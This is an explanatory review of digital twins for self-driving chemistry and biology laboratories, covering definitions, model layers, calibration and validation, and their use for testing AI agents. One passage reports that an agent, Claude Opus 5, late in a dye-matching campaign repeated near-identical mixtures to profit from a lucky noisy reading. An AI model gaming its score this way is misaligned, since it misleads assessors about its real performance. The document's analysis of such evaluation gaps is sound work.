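# Digital twins of self-driving chemistry and biology laboratories: how they are built, validated and used to test AI agents

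## What a digital twin of a laboratory is

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical system. Data from the system keep the model up to date, and people or software use the model to predict or guide what the system does. Chemists and biologists have begun to build twins of self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. A twin might predict how much liquid a robot will dispense, what colour a mixture will turn, or whether an overnight run will finish.

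### A robot that mixes dyes

Colour matching is a common first exercise for a self-driving laboratory because food dye is cheap and harmless, and the work uses the same pipetting and measuring steps as much of chemistry and biology. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such laboratory. It has a commercial robot, red, yellow and blue food colouring in water, a plastic plate with 96 small wells, and a plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs. The aim is to reproduce a target mixture's absorbance at three wavelengths. Software proposes volumes of the three dyes and water that add up to 250 microlitres. The robot pipettes them into an empty well and mixes them, the plate reader measures the result, and the software uses that measurement to propose the next mixture. Each round takes about four and a half minutes, and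 in each of six campaigns the laboratory completed 48 rounds in about four hours without human intervention.

Qin and colleagues represent the physical laboratory as a function S. The input x is a list of four volumes, and the output S(x) is the three absorbances the plate reader returns. The task is to find the x that brings S(x) closest to the target. Nobody has an exact formula for S, so the only way to find its value is to run the robot. A digital twin of this laboratory would contain a substitute for S that a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second.

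Half the campaigns used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the mixture with the best expected improvement. The other half used an agent, an AI model that plans and issues laboratory actions through software tools and reacts to the results. The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5, which could write and run Python code before proposing each mixture. It matched all three targets to within the plate reader's error, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 mixtures for the first two targets and never matched the third. Each method had only one campaign per target, so this is weak evidence that the agent chooses mixtures better, and Qin and colleagues accept that a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

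Bigger laboratories have the same basic parts, which Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) list as automated instruments, AI, and orchestration software that coordinates them. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) call a system self-driving only if it completes at least one cycle of the scientific method by itself, with people stepping in only for anomalies. Their review also covers biology, including Adam, a system that designed and ran experiments on gene function in yeast.

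A dye-mixing robot can also be used to rehearse work for a more expensive laboratory. Lo, Baird and colleagues (2024) call such a low-cost physical stand-in a "frugal twin" in *Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science*. It has much the same purpose as a digital twin, but it is real hardware, so it is subject to spills and measurement error.

### Twins, simulators and shadows

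A simulator is a model that a computer can run forward in time, whether or not it is tied to a particular laboratory. For example, a programmer could write a simulator of dye mixing using textbook optics and made-up dye strengths, and it might be useful for teaching or for debugging an optimiser. To become a digital twin of Qin and colleagues' laboratory, it would need data from that laboratory, such as the strength of the dyes currently in use, the volume left in each reservoir and which wells are already full. Its predictions would also have to affect what the laboratory does next.

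The term "digital twin" came out of planning work at NASA around 2010 and has since been defined in many ways. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (US National Academies, 2024) gives a good reference definition. It describes a digital twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is dynamically updated with data from its physical counterpart, has predictive capability, and "informs decisions that realize value". The committee took most of this from a 2020 aerospace definition. It added the requirement to predict because a twin that cannot go beyond existing data is little help with a decision. It also added a sentence that makes "bidirectional interaction between the virtual and the physical" central. A person may carry out the step from virtual to physical, as when a technician refills a reservoir before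 going home because the twin forecasts that the blue dye will run out overnight.

Another common definition, from Kritzinger and Karner (2018) in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, is stricter on this point. They sorted the literature by how closely the digital object and the physical one connect. According to *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a digital model has no automatic data flow in either direction. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the physical system but sends nothing back. A digital twin has automatic flow both ways, so the system that relies on a technician with a dye bottle would be a shadow. Kritzinger and Karner found little work on full twins and more on models and shadows.

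Laboratory papers use the term more freely. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *From Platform to Knowledge Graph*, use it for a connected virtual representation of the equipment and its status, which need not predict anything. Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026) put "towards" before "a digital twin" in the title of *MATTERIX*, and leave live feedback from laboratory sensors to future versions. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) describes a model that its authors think is highly unlikely, for security reasons, to control the system it tracks. They therefore build a digital shadow, but still call it a twin. Marketing uses the term even more loosely. Russell, in *Digital Twins for Laboratories*, found it applied to everything from 3D floor-plan software to full simulation environments.

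A single system can also meet some parts of the definition but not others. *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling* (Ayeche, Sid and colleagues, 2026) describes RAINBOT, a dye-mixing robot converted from a 3D printer for 1,400 US dollars. Its "digital twin" is a 3D view in a web browser. The same page shows live colour measurements and lets an operator start, stop and steer the robot, so data move both ways. But the 3D view follows the commands sent to the motors. It would keep moving if the carriage jammed, so a separate webcam records the carriage's actual position. The 3D view also does not predict colours. For tests before the physical runs, the team supplied a synthetic formula for how colours mix.

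*Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a system closer to a digital twin in the strict sense. Its software polls each device and updates the twin, compares camera views with rendered views to correct equipment positions, and uses feedback from physical runs for calibration. The twin also affects the physical laboratory, because its simulations help to generate safety rules that every command to the laboratory must pass.

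For testing an AI agent inside a twin, the data flowing from the laboratory to the twin matter more than the data flowing back, because nothing reaches the physical robot during the test. The result is reliable only to the extent that the model matches the laboratory at the time.

### The layers of a laboratory twin

Twins differ a good deal in how much of the laboratory they cover. A complete twin would have all of the following layers, but most have only some.

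- Geometry and motion: where the robot, the plates and the instruments stand, how the arm moves and what it might hit. The twin in *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026) covers little else, since its users only need to see whether a robot can build a proposed layout of optical components.
- The state of containers and consumables: how much liquid is in each well, which pipette tips are left, which lid is on. Qin and colleagues' robot takes a fresh tip for each mixture from a rack of 96, so two campaigns of 48 empty the rack. A twin that does not count tips would let a third campaign begin.
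- Instrument behaviour: what each device does on command, how long it takes and where its limits lie. The plate reader in the same laboratory measures absorbance up to 4.0. A twin that returned 5.2 for a very dark well would be a model of some other instrument.
- Physical and chemical processes: mixing, heating, evaporation, reaction. Water evaporated from Ayeche and colleagues' plate at 1.6 to 1.8 milligrams a minute, which comes to about 100 microlitres over an hour.
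- Biological processes: the growth, death and responses of living cells. Dyes have none, but a twin of Adam's laboratory would need a model of how yeast cultures grow.
- Measurement noise: the scatter and drift that separate an instrument's reading from what is in the well. Ayeche and colleagues filled ten wells with one green recipe, and pairs of wells differed by up to 2.0 units on the CIEDE2000 scale, a standard measure of colour difference on which zero means identical.

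Rihm, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar*, would also include the building, with its temperature and humidity, the inventory, and the people or robots who do the handling.

### Calibration, verification and validation

Suppose Qin and colleagues wanted a twin that predicts absorbance. A simple version assumes that each dye contributes in proportion to its volume and that water contributes nothing. The absorbance at one wavelength is then A = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where the x's are the volumes of red, yellow and blue dye and the a's are how strongly each dye absorbs at that wavelength.

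Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters so that it fits measured data. Here the modeller would measure a dozen mixtures and choose the a's that bring the formula closest to the readings. A model can fit well even if the modeller attributes an error to the wrong cause. Suppose the formula gives 0.40 for a well with 50 microlitres of blue dye, and the plate reader returns 0.43. The dye may be 8% stronger than the formula assumes, or the pipette may have delivered 54 microlitres. If the modeller adjusts the dye's strength when the pipette caused the error, the twin's predictions will be wrong as soon as the robot pipettes anything else. Absorbance readings of that one well cannot distinguish the two causes, but weighing the delivered liquid can. Ayeche and colleagues calibrated RAINBOT by weight. Its volumes depend on how long a motor presses the pipette's plunger, and they set the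 stroke to 0.256 seconds plus 0.098 seconds per 100 microlitres. Their earlier timing had delivered between 8% and 59% too much.

Verification means checking that the software solves its equations and applies its rules correctly, which can be done without a laboratory. In the dye twin, a well of pure water should give zero, doubling the volume of a dye should double its contribution, and no recipe should exceed 250 microlitres. Ayeche and colleagues checked their colour scores in this way by recalculating every score with an independent program, and the results agreed to within 0.01 units. This confirmed the arithmetic, but it could not show whether the phone camera had recorded the right colour.

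Validation means checking the model's predictions against real experiments for a stated context of use, meaning the question, conditions and decision that the predictions will serve. One would pick mixtures not used in the calibration, write down their predicted absorbances, and then have the robot make the mixtures. The proportional formula would probably pass for pale mixtures and fail for dark ones. Opus 5 met this problem in the campaign for the third target. It fitted a linear model after its first five mixtures and missed, because absorbance at 400 nanometres levels off when there is a lot of dye, and a straight line cannot reproduce that whatever the values of the a's. It then switched to curves that level off.

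Ayeche and colleagues tested RAINBOT's timing rule in a similar way, by dispensing water at seven volumes on three days and weighing it. From 200 to 1,000 microlitres, the average was within 2% of the intended volume. At 100 microlitres, it was 3.2% too high and individual dispenses varied by about 8%, so the rule is much more reliable for large transfers than for small ones. The team also repeated four dispenses, including one in which no liquid came out, and replaced the original results. That is defensible in a study of volumes, but a twin built from the remaining data would never simulate an empty dispense.

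The criteria for validating a simulator or twin depend on its use. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes simulators that train robots from twins in daily operation. The simulators are judged by whether practice on simulated variation supports performance in reality, and the twins by how accurate, timely and certain their estimates are. The National Academies' committee wants validation to continue for as long as a twin is in use, because sensors, software and the physical system all change.

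### Fidelity is a property of particular predictions

A digital twin can be accurate about one thing and wrong about another, although people often call a twin "high-fidelity" as if fidelity were a single quantity. *Digital Twin* (2019), a review of the field, lists the idea that a twin must be an exact 3D model as a misconception, and the National Academies' committee asks only that a model be fit for the decision at hand. A twin's appearance is a poor guide to its accuracy. MATTERIX renders its laboratories photorealistically, yet in a textbook iodine experiment the first reaction ran faster in the simulation than in the real beaker.

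A twin of a dye-mixing experiment could predict every reading perfectly and still be wrong about the colour. For Qin and colleagues' second target, the agent and the Bayesian optimiser arrived at mixtures with similar absorbances at the three measured wavelengths, but the two look different to the eye. A mixing formula can also be right about how colours combine and still give a poor idea of how many trials a real match takes. In tests on RAINBOT's synthetic mixing formula, the optimiser converged within 10 to 15 trials, which the team took as support for a budget of 24 physical trials per colour. In the physical campaigns, which ran on a faster commercial robot with the same set-up, none of the three colours came within tolerance. Ayeche and colleagues attribute this mainly to unstable preparation and measurement. When they made two of the target recipes again, the colour came out about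 3.5 units away from the original.

### Why twins interest people who assess AI agents

Physical trials of an AI agent are slow, costly and hard to repeat exactly. In Qin and colleagues' laboratory, the agent took 19 seconds on average to choose a mixture, and the robot then took about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. A thousand campaigns on one such robot would take more than five months. The laboratory also changes between trials, as the shifted colours on Ayeche and colleagues' plates show, so agents tested on different days face slightly different conditions. A twin can run many campaigns at once and start every agent from an identical state. How much an assessor learns from a twin depends on which layers it contains. Late in its campaigns, Opus 5 attributed the remaining error to noise and kept proposing almost the same mixture, so that a lucky reading would improve its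 score. This tactic would not work in a twin without measurement noise, so an assessor might never see it.

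## Deciding what the twin must predict and how accurately

Before building any of these layers, an assessor has to decide which ones the test needs and how accurate each must be. Engineers who simulate medical devices have a procedure for this that transfers well to laboratories. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published it in 2018 as the verification and validation standard V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

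### Writing down the context of use

Suppose Qin and colleagues wanted a twin to help them decide whether to let a new agent run a 48-round dye campaign overnight, with nobody in the building. They would start with the question they need answered. In an FDA webinar with the same title as the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) advised that this question should concern the real world and should not be as broad as "Is the device safe?" "Will the agent complete 48 rounds without running out of tips or dye?" would be about right. "Is the twin accurate?" concerns the model instead of the real world, and "Is the agent good at chemistry?" is too broad.

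The context of use then states what the twin will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be used. Here the twin might run the agent's campaign 100 times before a technician watches one physical campaign. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) also calls for a description of the data behind the model and recommends a separate assessment table for each question.

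The question determines the quantities of interest, which are the number of tips used, the amount of dye drawn from each reservoir, and the finishing time. The twin must also return plausible absorbances, though they are not a quantity of interest, because the agent uses them to choose its next mixture, and its choices determine how much dye it uses. The same complication arises whenever the system being tested reacts to the model's output.

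The next decision is the range of conditions the twin must cover, such as the plate type, the dyes and the smallest volume the agent may request. The range also includes time. According to *Physical AI*, a twin in daily operation must include a statement of how far ahead its estimates hold. For example, a forecast of reservoir levels that is accurate for four hours may be poor after a weekend of evaporation.

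The tolerable error depends on how close the prediction comes to a limit that matters. To judge whether shear stress in a nozzle is low enough to leave red blood cells intact, *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes comparing the gap between simulation and experiment with the gap between the simulation and the damage threshold. In the dye laboratory, suppose the blue reservoir holds 5 millilitres. If the twin predicts that the agent will use 3 millilitres, actual use could be 50% higher without emptying the reservoir, but if it predicts 4.8, an error of about 4% would empty it.

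The laboratory's repeatability limits how tight a useful tolerance can be. Individual 100-microlitre dispenses on Ayeche and colleagues' robot varied by about 8%, so no twin could reliably predict a single one to within 2%. A twin could predict their average and spread, so the tolerance should apply to those.

### How much evidence a decision needs

V&V 40 bases the amount of evidence a model needs on its risk, which depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, *In silico trials*, 2021). In M15, the FDA rates both as low, medium or high, and generally treats influence as high when the model is the only evidence. Because risk is assessed for a particular question, the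 same twin can be low-risk in one use and high-risk in another.

A modeller can lower the risk by relying on the model for less of the decision. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) uses a simulation only to identify the worst-case size of a knee-implant component, which then goes through a physical fatigue test. A laboratory twin could similarly help choose which of an agent's ten draft protocols to try first on the robot, and a bad choice would waste a plate and some dye. The twin would need far more supporting evidence if it were the only basis for letting the agent run an expensive instrument unattended overnight.

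After rating the risk, the modeller uses that rating to set a target for each kind of evidence. For physical tests, Pathmanathan gives a scale from a single sample, to several samples but too few for statistics, to a statistically relevant number.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the procedure to a simulation of a bending test on the titanium plates that surgeons fix to broken ribs. The simulation had two intended uses. In the first, it would be the only evidence on whether extra screw holes weaken the plate, and Park and Lee required it to agree with physical tests to within 5%. In the second, physical tests would accompany its predictions for new pre-bent shapes, and they allowed 10%. They tested four plates of the existing design, and the simulation came within 5% on all five quantities of interest. It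 then predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. This change is far smaller than the allowed error, and they did not bend a plate with extra holes to check it. Errors common to both designs may cancel when the two are compared, but a physical test is needed to confirm that they do.

In medicine, the closest counterpart to testing an agent in a twin is using simulated patients to develop devices that adjust critical-care treatment automatically. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* applies the same rule to these simulations, requiring credibility to match the model risk. The ratings still rest on judgement, and they can make a twin look worse than it is if they ignore the risk of working without it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) recommends weighing a model's risk against its benefits and against the risk of existing practice. If the existing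 practice is to try each new agent directly on the robot, even a rough twin may reduce accidents.

### Four claims about an agent

An assessor might use a twin to support any of the four claims below. Each needs different layers, and the tolerances are illustrations.

| Claim about the agent | What the twin must predict | Layers needed | Example of a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Its protocol runs without a collision" | Where everything is at each step, and the path of each movement | Geometry and motion; state of containers | Position error smaller than the narrowest gap |
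| "Its dilutions are within 5%" | Delivered volumes, their spread, and carryover between wells | Liquid behaviour; state of containers | Bias of at most 1.6% per step in a three-step series |
| "It can improve a yield" | How yield changes with conditions, and how much repeated measurements scatter | Reaction kinetics; measurement noise | Error in the difference between two conditions smaller than the improvement |
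| "It can find out why an assay failed" | The effect of each fault on every reading and check available to the agent | Realistic faults; instrument errors | Faults are as easy or hard to tell apart as in the laboratory |

**Collisions.** *PRISM* (2026) distinguishes simulated checks for collisions and joint limits from checks of a protocol's syntax and its compliance with hand-written rules. A protocol can pass the syntax and rule checks and still send an arm into a rack. To predict collisions, the twin has to track the state of containers, because a lid left on a plate or a tip left on a pipette changes the clearance, but it can ignore what the liquids are. Small errors in geometry can make its predictions wrong. In one of Darvish and colleagues' pouring trials, the simulation gave a false alarm because the simulated and real tables were different sizes. The beaker fell off the simulated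 table, but the physical pour succeeded. A simulated table larger than the real one could produce a false clearance, where a run passes in the twin but fails in the laboratory.

**Dilutions.** Errors compound when a robot dilutes a sample repeatedly. If each of three steps comes out 5% too concentrated, the final solution is 1.05³, or about 1.16, times as strong as intended. To keep the final error within 5%, each step must be within about 1.6%. Carryover, the liquid that a tip carries from one well to the next, can cause errors just as large. One microlitre from a well ten times as concentrated raises the concentration of a 100-microlitre well by about 9%. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), another paper on RAINBOT, lists carryover, positioning accuracy and the reliability of tip handling among the properties still to be measured on that robot.

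The twin must also get the spread of volumes right. In Darvish and colleagues' ten pouring trials, the robot poured 59.6 ± 7.9 millilitres on average, and the simulation gave 61.3 ± 4.4. The averages differ by 3%, but the simulated pours varied much less. If the spreads are standard deviations of a normal distribution, about half of the simulated pours would fall within 5% of their average, against fewer than a third of the real ones. An assessor who relied on the simulation would therefore overestimate how often the robot stays within a 5% limit.

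**Yields.** To test whether an agent can improve a yield, the twin must correctly predict which conditions give higher yields. If its yields are all 10 percentage points too high, the agent can still find the best temperature. An artificial limit is more harmful. In Darvish and colleagues' simulation of a textbook reaction between ethanol and hydroiodic acid, the reaction proceeds only between 30 and 70 °C, a range set by the user. An agent would therefore find that no product forms at 75 °C, whether or not it would in a real flask.

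Noise matters because a lucky reading can be mistaken for an improvement, as could have happened in Opus 5's late rounds. Suppose an agent tries 20 conditions that all have the same true yield, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 readings will be about 5.6 points above the true yield. If the twin has no noise, an agent that reports its best run without repeating it will look as good as one that repeats the run first.

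**Failed assays.** An assay is a test that measures the amount or activity of a substance. If a colour-based assay reads 20% low, the cause could be a partly clogged tip, an old reagent or a faulty plate reader. An agent could narrow down the cause by weighing the plate, trying a fresh reagent or reading a reference plate. The twin therefore has to predict the result of each check under each fault, including faults the assessor introduces deliberately. Darvish and colleagues list clogging and equipment malfunction among the problems they have not yet addressed.

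A twin that is adequate for the collision claim gives no evidence about this last claim. Suppose it models geometry and containers perfectly, but always adds exactly 50 microlitres to the well's record when the agent orders 50. A clogged tip then changes nothing the agent can observe, so P(readings | clogged tip) = P(readings | no fault), and the readings contain no information about the clog. An excellent diagnostician and an agent that guesses would get the same score, however many times the assessor ran the test. Conversely, a twin that reproduced reagent and plate-reader faults realistically but didn't model the robot's arm would not help predict collisions.

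### What more detail costs

The computing time that extra detail adds varies widely. Park and Lee divided their simulated plate into elements 0.3 millimetres across. Reducing the elements to 0.25 millimetres nearly doubled the computing time, but changed the peak stress by only about 0.6% and left the force on the plate the same. Darvish and colleagues added heat transfer to 4,096 laboratory scenes running in parallel and slowed the simulation by only 3.4%. Their heat model is a short set of equations, whereas smaller elements multiply the number of equations to solve.

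A more detailed model also has more parameters to measure. Viceconti and colleagues warn that a more precise model is not necessarily more credible, because its extra parameters may be very uncertain and can make basic errors harder to find. Whether a parameter is worth measuring depends on what the model must predict. When Park and Lee varied the friction between the plate and the rollers that bend it, the predicted force at full bend went from 9% too low to 12% too high, but the predicted stiffness hardly changed.

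Some parameters cannot be estimated by collecting more data of the same kind. For example, absorbance readings alone cannot separate the strength of a dye, a, from the error of a pipette that delivers g times the requested volume, x. The predicted absorbance is A = a·g·x. Its sensitivity to a is g·x and its sensitivity to g is a·x, so their ratio is the same in every experiment. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues, 2026) describes software for finding such weaknesses and choosing experiments that reduce them. The software collects the sensitivities in a matrix Q and the measurement errors in a matrix Σ, then computes the information in an experiment as M = QᵀΣ⁻¹Q. When absorbances are the only data, M has no inverse because the ratio of the two sensitivities never changes. Weighing the liquid makes M invertible by adding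 a measurement that depends on g but not on a. A modeller who cannot weigh the liquid would do better to combine a and g into one parameter and use the twin only with the same dye and pipette.

Maintenance is the easiest work to overlook. Any software update or replaced pipette can make part of the twin wrong, so a twin with more parts needs more maintenance. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, report that changes in software versions complicate long-term maintenance and that converting data from older instruments to a common format is labour-intensive. The National Academies' committee found that maintenance gets little attention in the literature on digital twins.

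A simple model is therefore the better choice when the prediction is far from any limit that matters, when nobody can measure the parameters of a detailed model, or when the simple model is already exact, as subtraction is for counting the remaining pipette tips. Sometimes no model is needed. The robot can find out how one dye mixture will turn out by making and measuring it.

### The case for a general twin

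Some researchers would rather build one detailed twin and use it for many purposes, because they cannot foresee what they will want from it. *Self-Building Labs* uses a single twin to help robots develop new skills, check workflows, support safety analysis and test laboratory layouts. Darvish and colleagues spent three years building an earlier robotic laboratory without simulation, and they now offer a shared library of simulated equipment so that others need not start from scratch. The National Academies' committee also supports long-term investment in twins, as assets to maintain alongside their physical counterparts.

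A twin used to test AI agents must cover more actions than one used to test a fixed protocol. A fixed protocol uses only the actions its author wrote down, but an agent may also weigh a plate, warm a sample or rerun a control. If the twin covers only the expected actions, it will either reject the others or return meaningless results, and the assessor will underrate a resourceful agent.

But a general twin reduces the work of construction more than the work of validation. Park and Lee could use one set of checks for both contexts of use because the quantities were the same and the checks met the stricter standard. They kept the model's range narrow and would require further evidence for any plate outside the family they had tested. Checks on a robot's movements, however, cannot replace checks on its chemistry.

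A reasonable compromise is to build the shared parts for general use and add the rest when a particular claim requires it. Almost every test uses the laboratory's geometry and the record of its containers, so these are worth building well at the start. Kinetics and faults can wait until someone has a question that needs them and data to check them against. The National Academies' committee allows for this, since its idea of a "fit for purpose" twin includes changing the models to suit the decision. In the meantime, the twin can stop a run and record the reason whenever an agent attempts something that no layer covers. The assessor can then exclude the run from the agent's score and see which layer to build next.

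## Modelling robots, containers and liquid handling

The parts common to laboratory twins are a 3D layout and a record of what each container holds. Modellers can build the layout with existing tools from robotics and film animation. Liquids are harder to model, because a pipette tip can move to exactly the right place and still deliver too little liquid. Three systems from 2026 tackle different parts of the problem. MATTERIX, from Darvish and colleagues, simulates the physics of handling glassware and pouring. PRISM checks whether robots would collide or reach for missing plates. VERID, from Google, tracks every volume and pipette tip.

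### Building the virtual equipment

A modeller begins by finding or making a 3D model of each device. The *PRISM* team, at Argonne National Laboratory, took computer-aided design files from manufacturers and public repositories. Where no file exists, software can reconstruct an object from a video of it. Darvish and colleagues do this with neural radiance fields, a method that adjusts a function describing the scene at every point in space until images computed from it match the video frames. The video gives the object's shape and colour, but the user has to enter its mass, and friction starts from a default value. In *Self-Building Labs*, an AI agent reconstructs the equipment. MATTERIX comes with a library of ready-made models, including robot arms, a liquid handler and a dozen kinds of labware. A user can set up a workstation by listing objects and their positions in a configuration file.

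A design file has no moving parts, so the modeller adds joints, which define how each part can slide or turn. *PRISM* places the joints in its models at positions measured on the physical robots. A model also needs collision shapes, the surfaces that the physics software uses to test for contact. Contact tests are fastest for convex shapes, which have no hollows. But a single convex shape around a beaker would close its mouth, so the software divides the beaker into several convex pieces. MATTERIX also supports a more precise option, the signed distance field, which gives the distance from any point to an object's surface and is negative inside the object. Two objects overlap if any point on one has a negative distance to the other.

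The virtual equipment must then be placed to match the real lab. *PRISM* measured the room and positioned its virtual robots accordingly. Its robots move only between predefined positions, so it aimed for a workable layout rather than an exact one. Locating a beaker that could be anywhere on a bench requires a camera. MATTERIX uses FoundationPose, a pre-trained vision model that compares the camera image with the object's 3D model, which the twin already contains. FoundationPose starts from many guesses at the object's position and orientation, refines them with a neural network and keeps the one with the highest score.

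A twin that takes object positions from the robot's own camera can fail to detect the camera's errors. If the estimated position of a beaker is two centimetres off, the simulated beaker and gripper both use that position, so the simulated grasp succeeds. The physical gripper goes to the same position and misses the beaker. An independent measurement, such as one from a second camera or a force sensor in the gripper, would reveal the error.

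Finally, the simulated devices must accept the same commands as the physical ones. Argonne's laboratory runs on control software called MADSci, which sends each robot its instructions and waits for a reply. *PRISM* left MADSci unchanged and replaced only the modules that connect it to the robots. The new modules pass each command to the simulation, which moves the virtual robot and sends back a completion or error message. Similarly, in *Self-Building Labs*, the choice of endpoint determines whether an operation runs in the twin or in the laboratory.

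MATTERIX can link the virtual and physical robots more closely by passing the virtual robot's new state to the physical robot after each simulation step. The physical robot then moves to match it. Its arm runs in a compliant mode that gives way slightly on contact to absorb small mismatches, and it stops if the force exceeds a safety limit.

According to *PRISM*, running the same control software in simulation and in the laboratory gives confidence that protocols will behave similarly, because only the robots differ. This is a good reason to trust the scheduling and the command format, but a weaker reason to trust the outcome, because the simulated robots may not behave like the physical ones.

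### Simulating grasping and pouring

MATTERIX builds on Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robotics simulator, which computes how solid objects move and collide. It represents liquids and powders as particles and moves them with position-based dynamics, a method from computer graphics. At each time step, the software moves every particle, then adjusts the positions until they satisfy constraints such as constant density. The method works with large time steps, which makes it fast enough for real-time use.

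A robotics simulator has no built-in rule for what happens when a pipette picks up a tip or someone switches on a heater. Darvish and colleagues added a "semantics engine" to supply these rules. It extends the physical state x, which includes positions and speeds, with a list l of yes-or-no values, such as whether a heater is on, and a list s of continuous quantities, such as the temperature of a beaker. The simulation advances by y(t+1) = G(y, a), where y combines x, l and s, and a represents the robot's or user's actions.

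When a liquid handler's pipette enters a tip to draw up dye, the engine records the tip as loaded and changes the physics so that the tip moves with the pipette. On the command to aspirate, the engine checks that the tip is inside the liquid before transferring any. It handles heat the same way, transferring heat to a beaker only while the beaker touches a hotter heater. These rules make it possible to simulate long procedures, but each is only as realistic as its author makes it. For example, if the aspiration rule always fills the tip with the requested volume, the simulation can't reproduce the error of a tip drawing air.

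The team tested the system on a physical robot arm, which had to pick up a beaker and place it on a hot plate. It succeeded in 9 of 12 trials. In two failures the arm did not grasp the beaker correctly, and in one it misplaced the beaker on the plate. Darvish and colleagues attribute the failures to several sources, including errors in the estimated position, camera calibration, and differences in size between the digital and real objects. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. This rate also does not measure how well the twin predicts the robot's success. Measuring that would require recording whether the simulated robot succeeded in each trial and counting how often the simulated and real outcomes agreed.

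In the pouring experiment, the arm grasped a beaker of water and poured the water into another. It succeeded in 9 of 10 physical trials. The other failed because a bad grasp let the beaker slide, which caused a large error in its estimated position. The average volumes poured in reality and in simulation differed by about 3%, but the physical beaker started with 101.77 millilitres and the simulated one with 100. As a share of the starting volume, the robot poured 58.6% in reality and 61.3% in simulation, a relative difference of about 4.5%.

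The simulated pours also varied less than the real ones (± 4.4 millilitres against ± 7.9), but with only about ten pours of each kind, the difference is uncertain. If the figures are standard deviations and the true spreads were equal, a ratio this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. There are still good reasons to expect a simulation to vary too little. Darvish and colleagues mention differences in starting volume, slight variations in beaker size and the behaviour of real water. A modeller could reproduce some of this variation by measuring how much starting volumes and beaker sizes vary, then drawing new values for each simulated pour.

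A third demonstration combined an arm with an Opentrons OT-2, a benchtop liquid-handling robot common in academic laboratories. The arm loaded a dispensing rack, a tip rack and a reservoir into the OT-2, which then picked up tips and began dispensing. The team had developed the whole procedure in simulation and transferred it without retraining. This is good evidence that the twin's geometry was accurate for that set-up, but it is little evidence about liquid handling, because the team did not report how much liquid the OT-2 delivered.

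### Finding collisions and missing steps

The *PRISM* system uses language models to turn a description of an experiment into commands for several robots. This is difficult because even a short instruction like "seal the plate" involves several steps. An arm has to fetch the plate from wherever it is and carry it to the sealing machine, which then has to run. Some devices must also open before the arm can insert a plate and close before they can start.

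MADSci checks that the resulting file is complete, that the named robots exist and that each command has suitable settings. The simulation then runs the commands and checks for three kinds of error. The first is contact between objects, except for intended contact such as a gripper holding a plate. The second is an attempt to pick up something that isn't there, which the simulation detects by projecting a line to the pickup point. The third is a position that is out of reach or would bend a joint too far. When the simulation finds an error, it stops and returns a description in plain English, which might name the two objects that collided. The language model uses this description to revise the protocol.

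The team asked six language models to write a protocol for quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR), a standard method that copies a piece of DNA by repeated heating and cooling and measures the amount by fluorescence. The correct protocol has 18 robot commands. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote it correctly on the first attempt. The other five models all omitted the commands to open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and the plate reader before inserting the plate. In a physical laboratory, the arm would have pushed the plate against a closed lid.

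With feedback from the simulation, the models corrected these errors within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took two, because a message about one closed device led them to fix the other as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the device in the message and took another attempt to fix the other.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed the simulation on its third attempt, but its protocol never removed the seal from the plate before the final reading. A human researcher noticed the missing step. Otherwise, the robots would have executed every command and the reading would have been wrong, so the simulation's pass was a false clearance. The simulation could not catch the error because it checks positions and contact, and a sealed plate fits into the reader just as an open one does. It would catch the error if it tracked whether each plate was sealed and had a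 rule that the reader accepts only unsealed plates. MATTERIX's semantics engine stores this kind of value.

*PRISM* reports an ablation that removed the simulation to test whether a model could correct a protocol without it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that sent two plates through the procedure and left both in the plate reader, which holds only one, then asked the model to review its own work. It found the conflict and moved the first plate to an exchange station. It then found that the second plate needed that station, and moved the first plate back to the liquid handler. After a final review it declared the protocol ready, but the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices, and some plates were turned the wrong way for the transfer.

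The ablation shows that a language model can reason well about a conflict between steps and still miss simple physical errors. It is weak evidence of how much the simulation helps, because it used one model and one plan, and the team describes no matching attempt with the simulation switched on. The benefit may also be smaller for current models, since all six models in the study date from 2025 and one of them needed no correction for the ordinary protocol.

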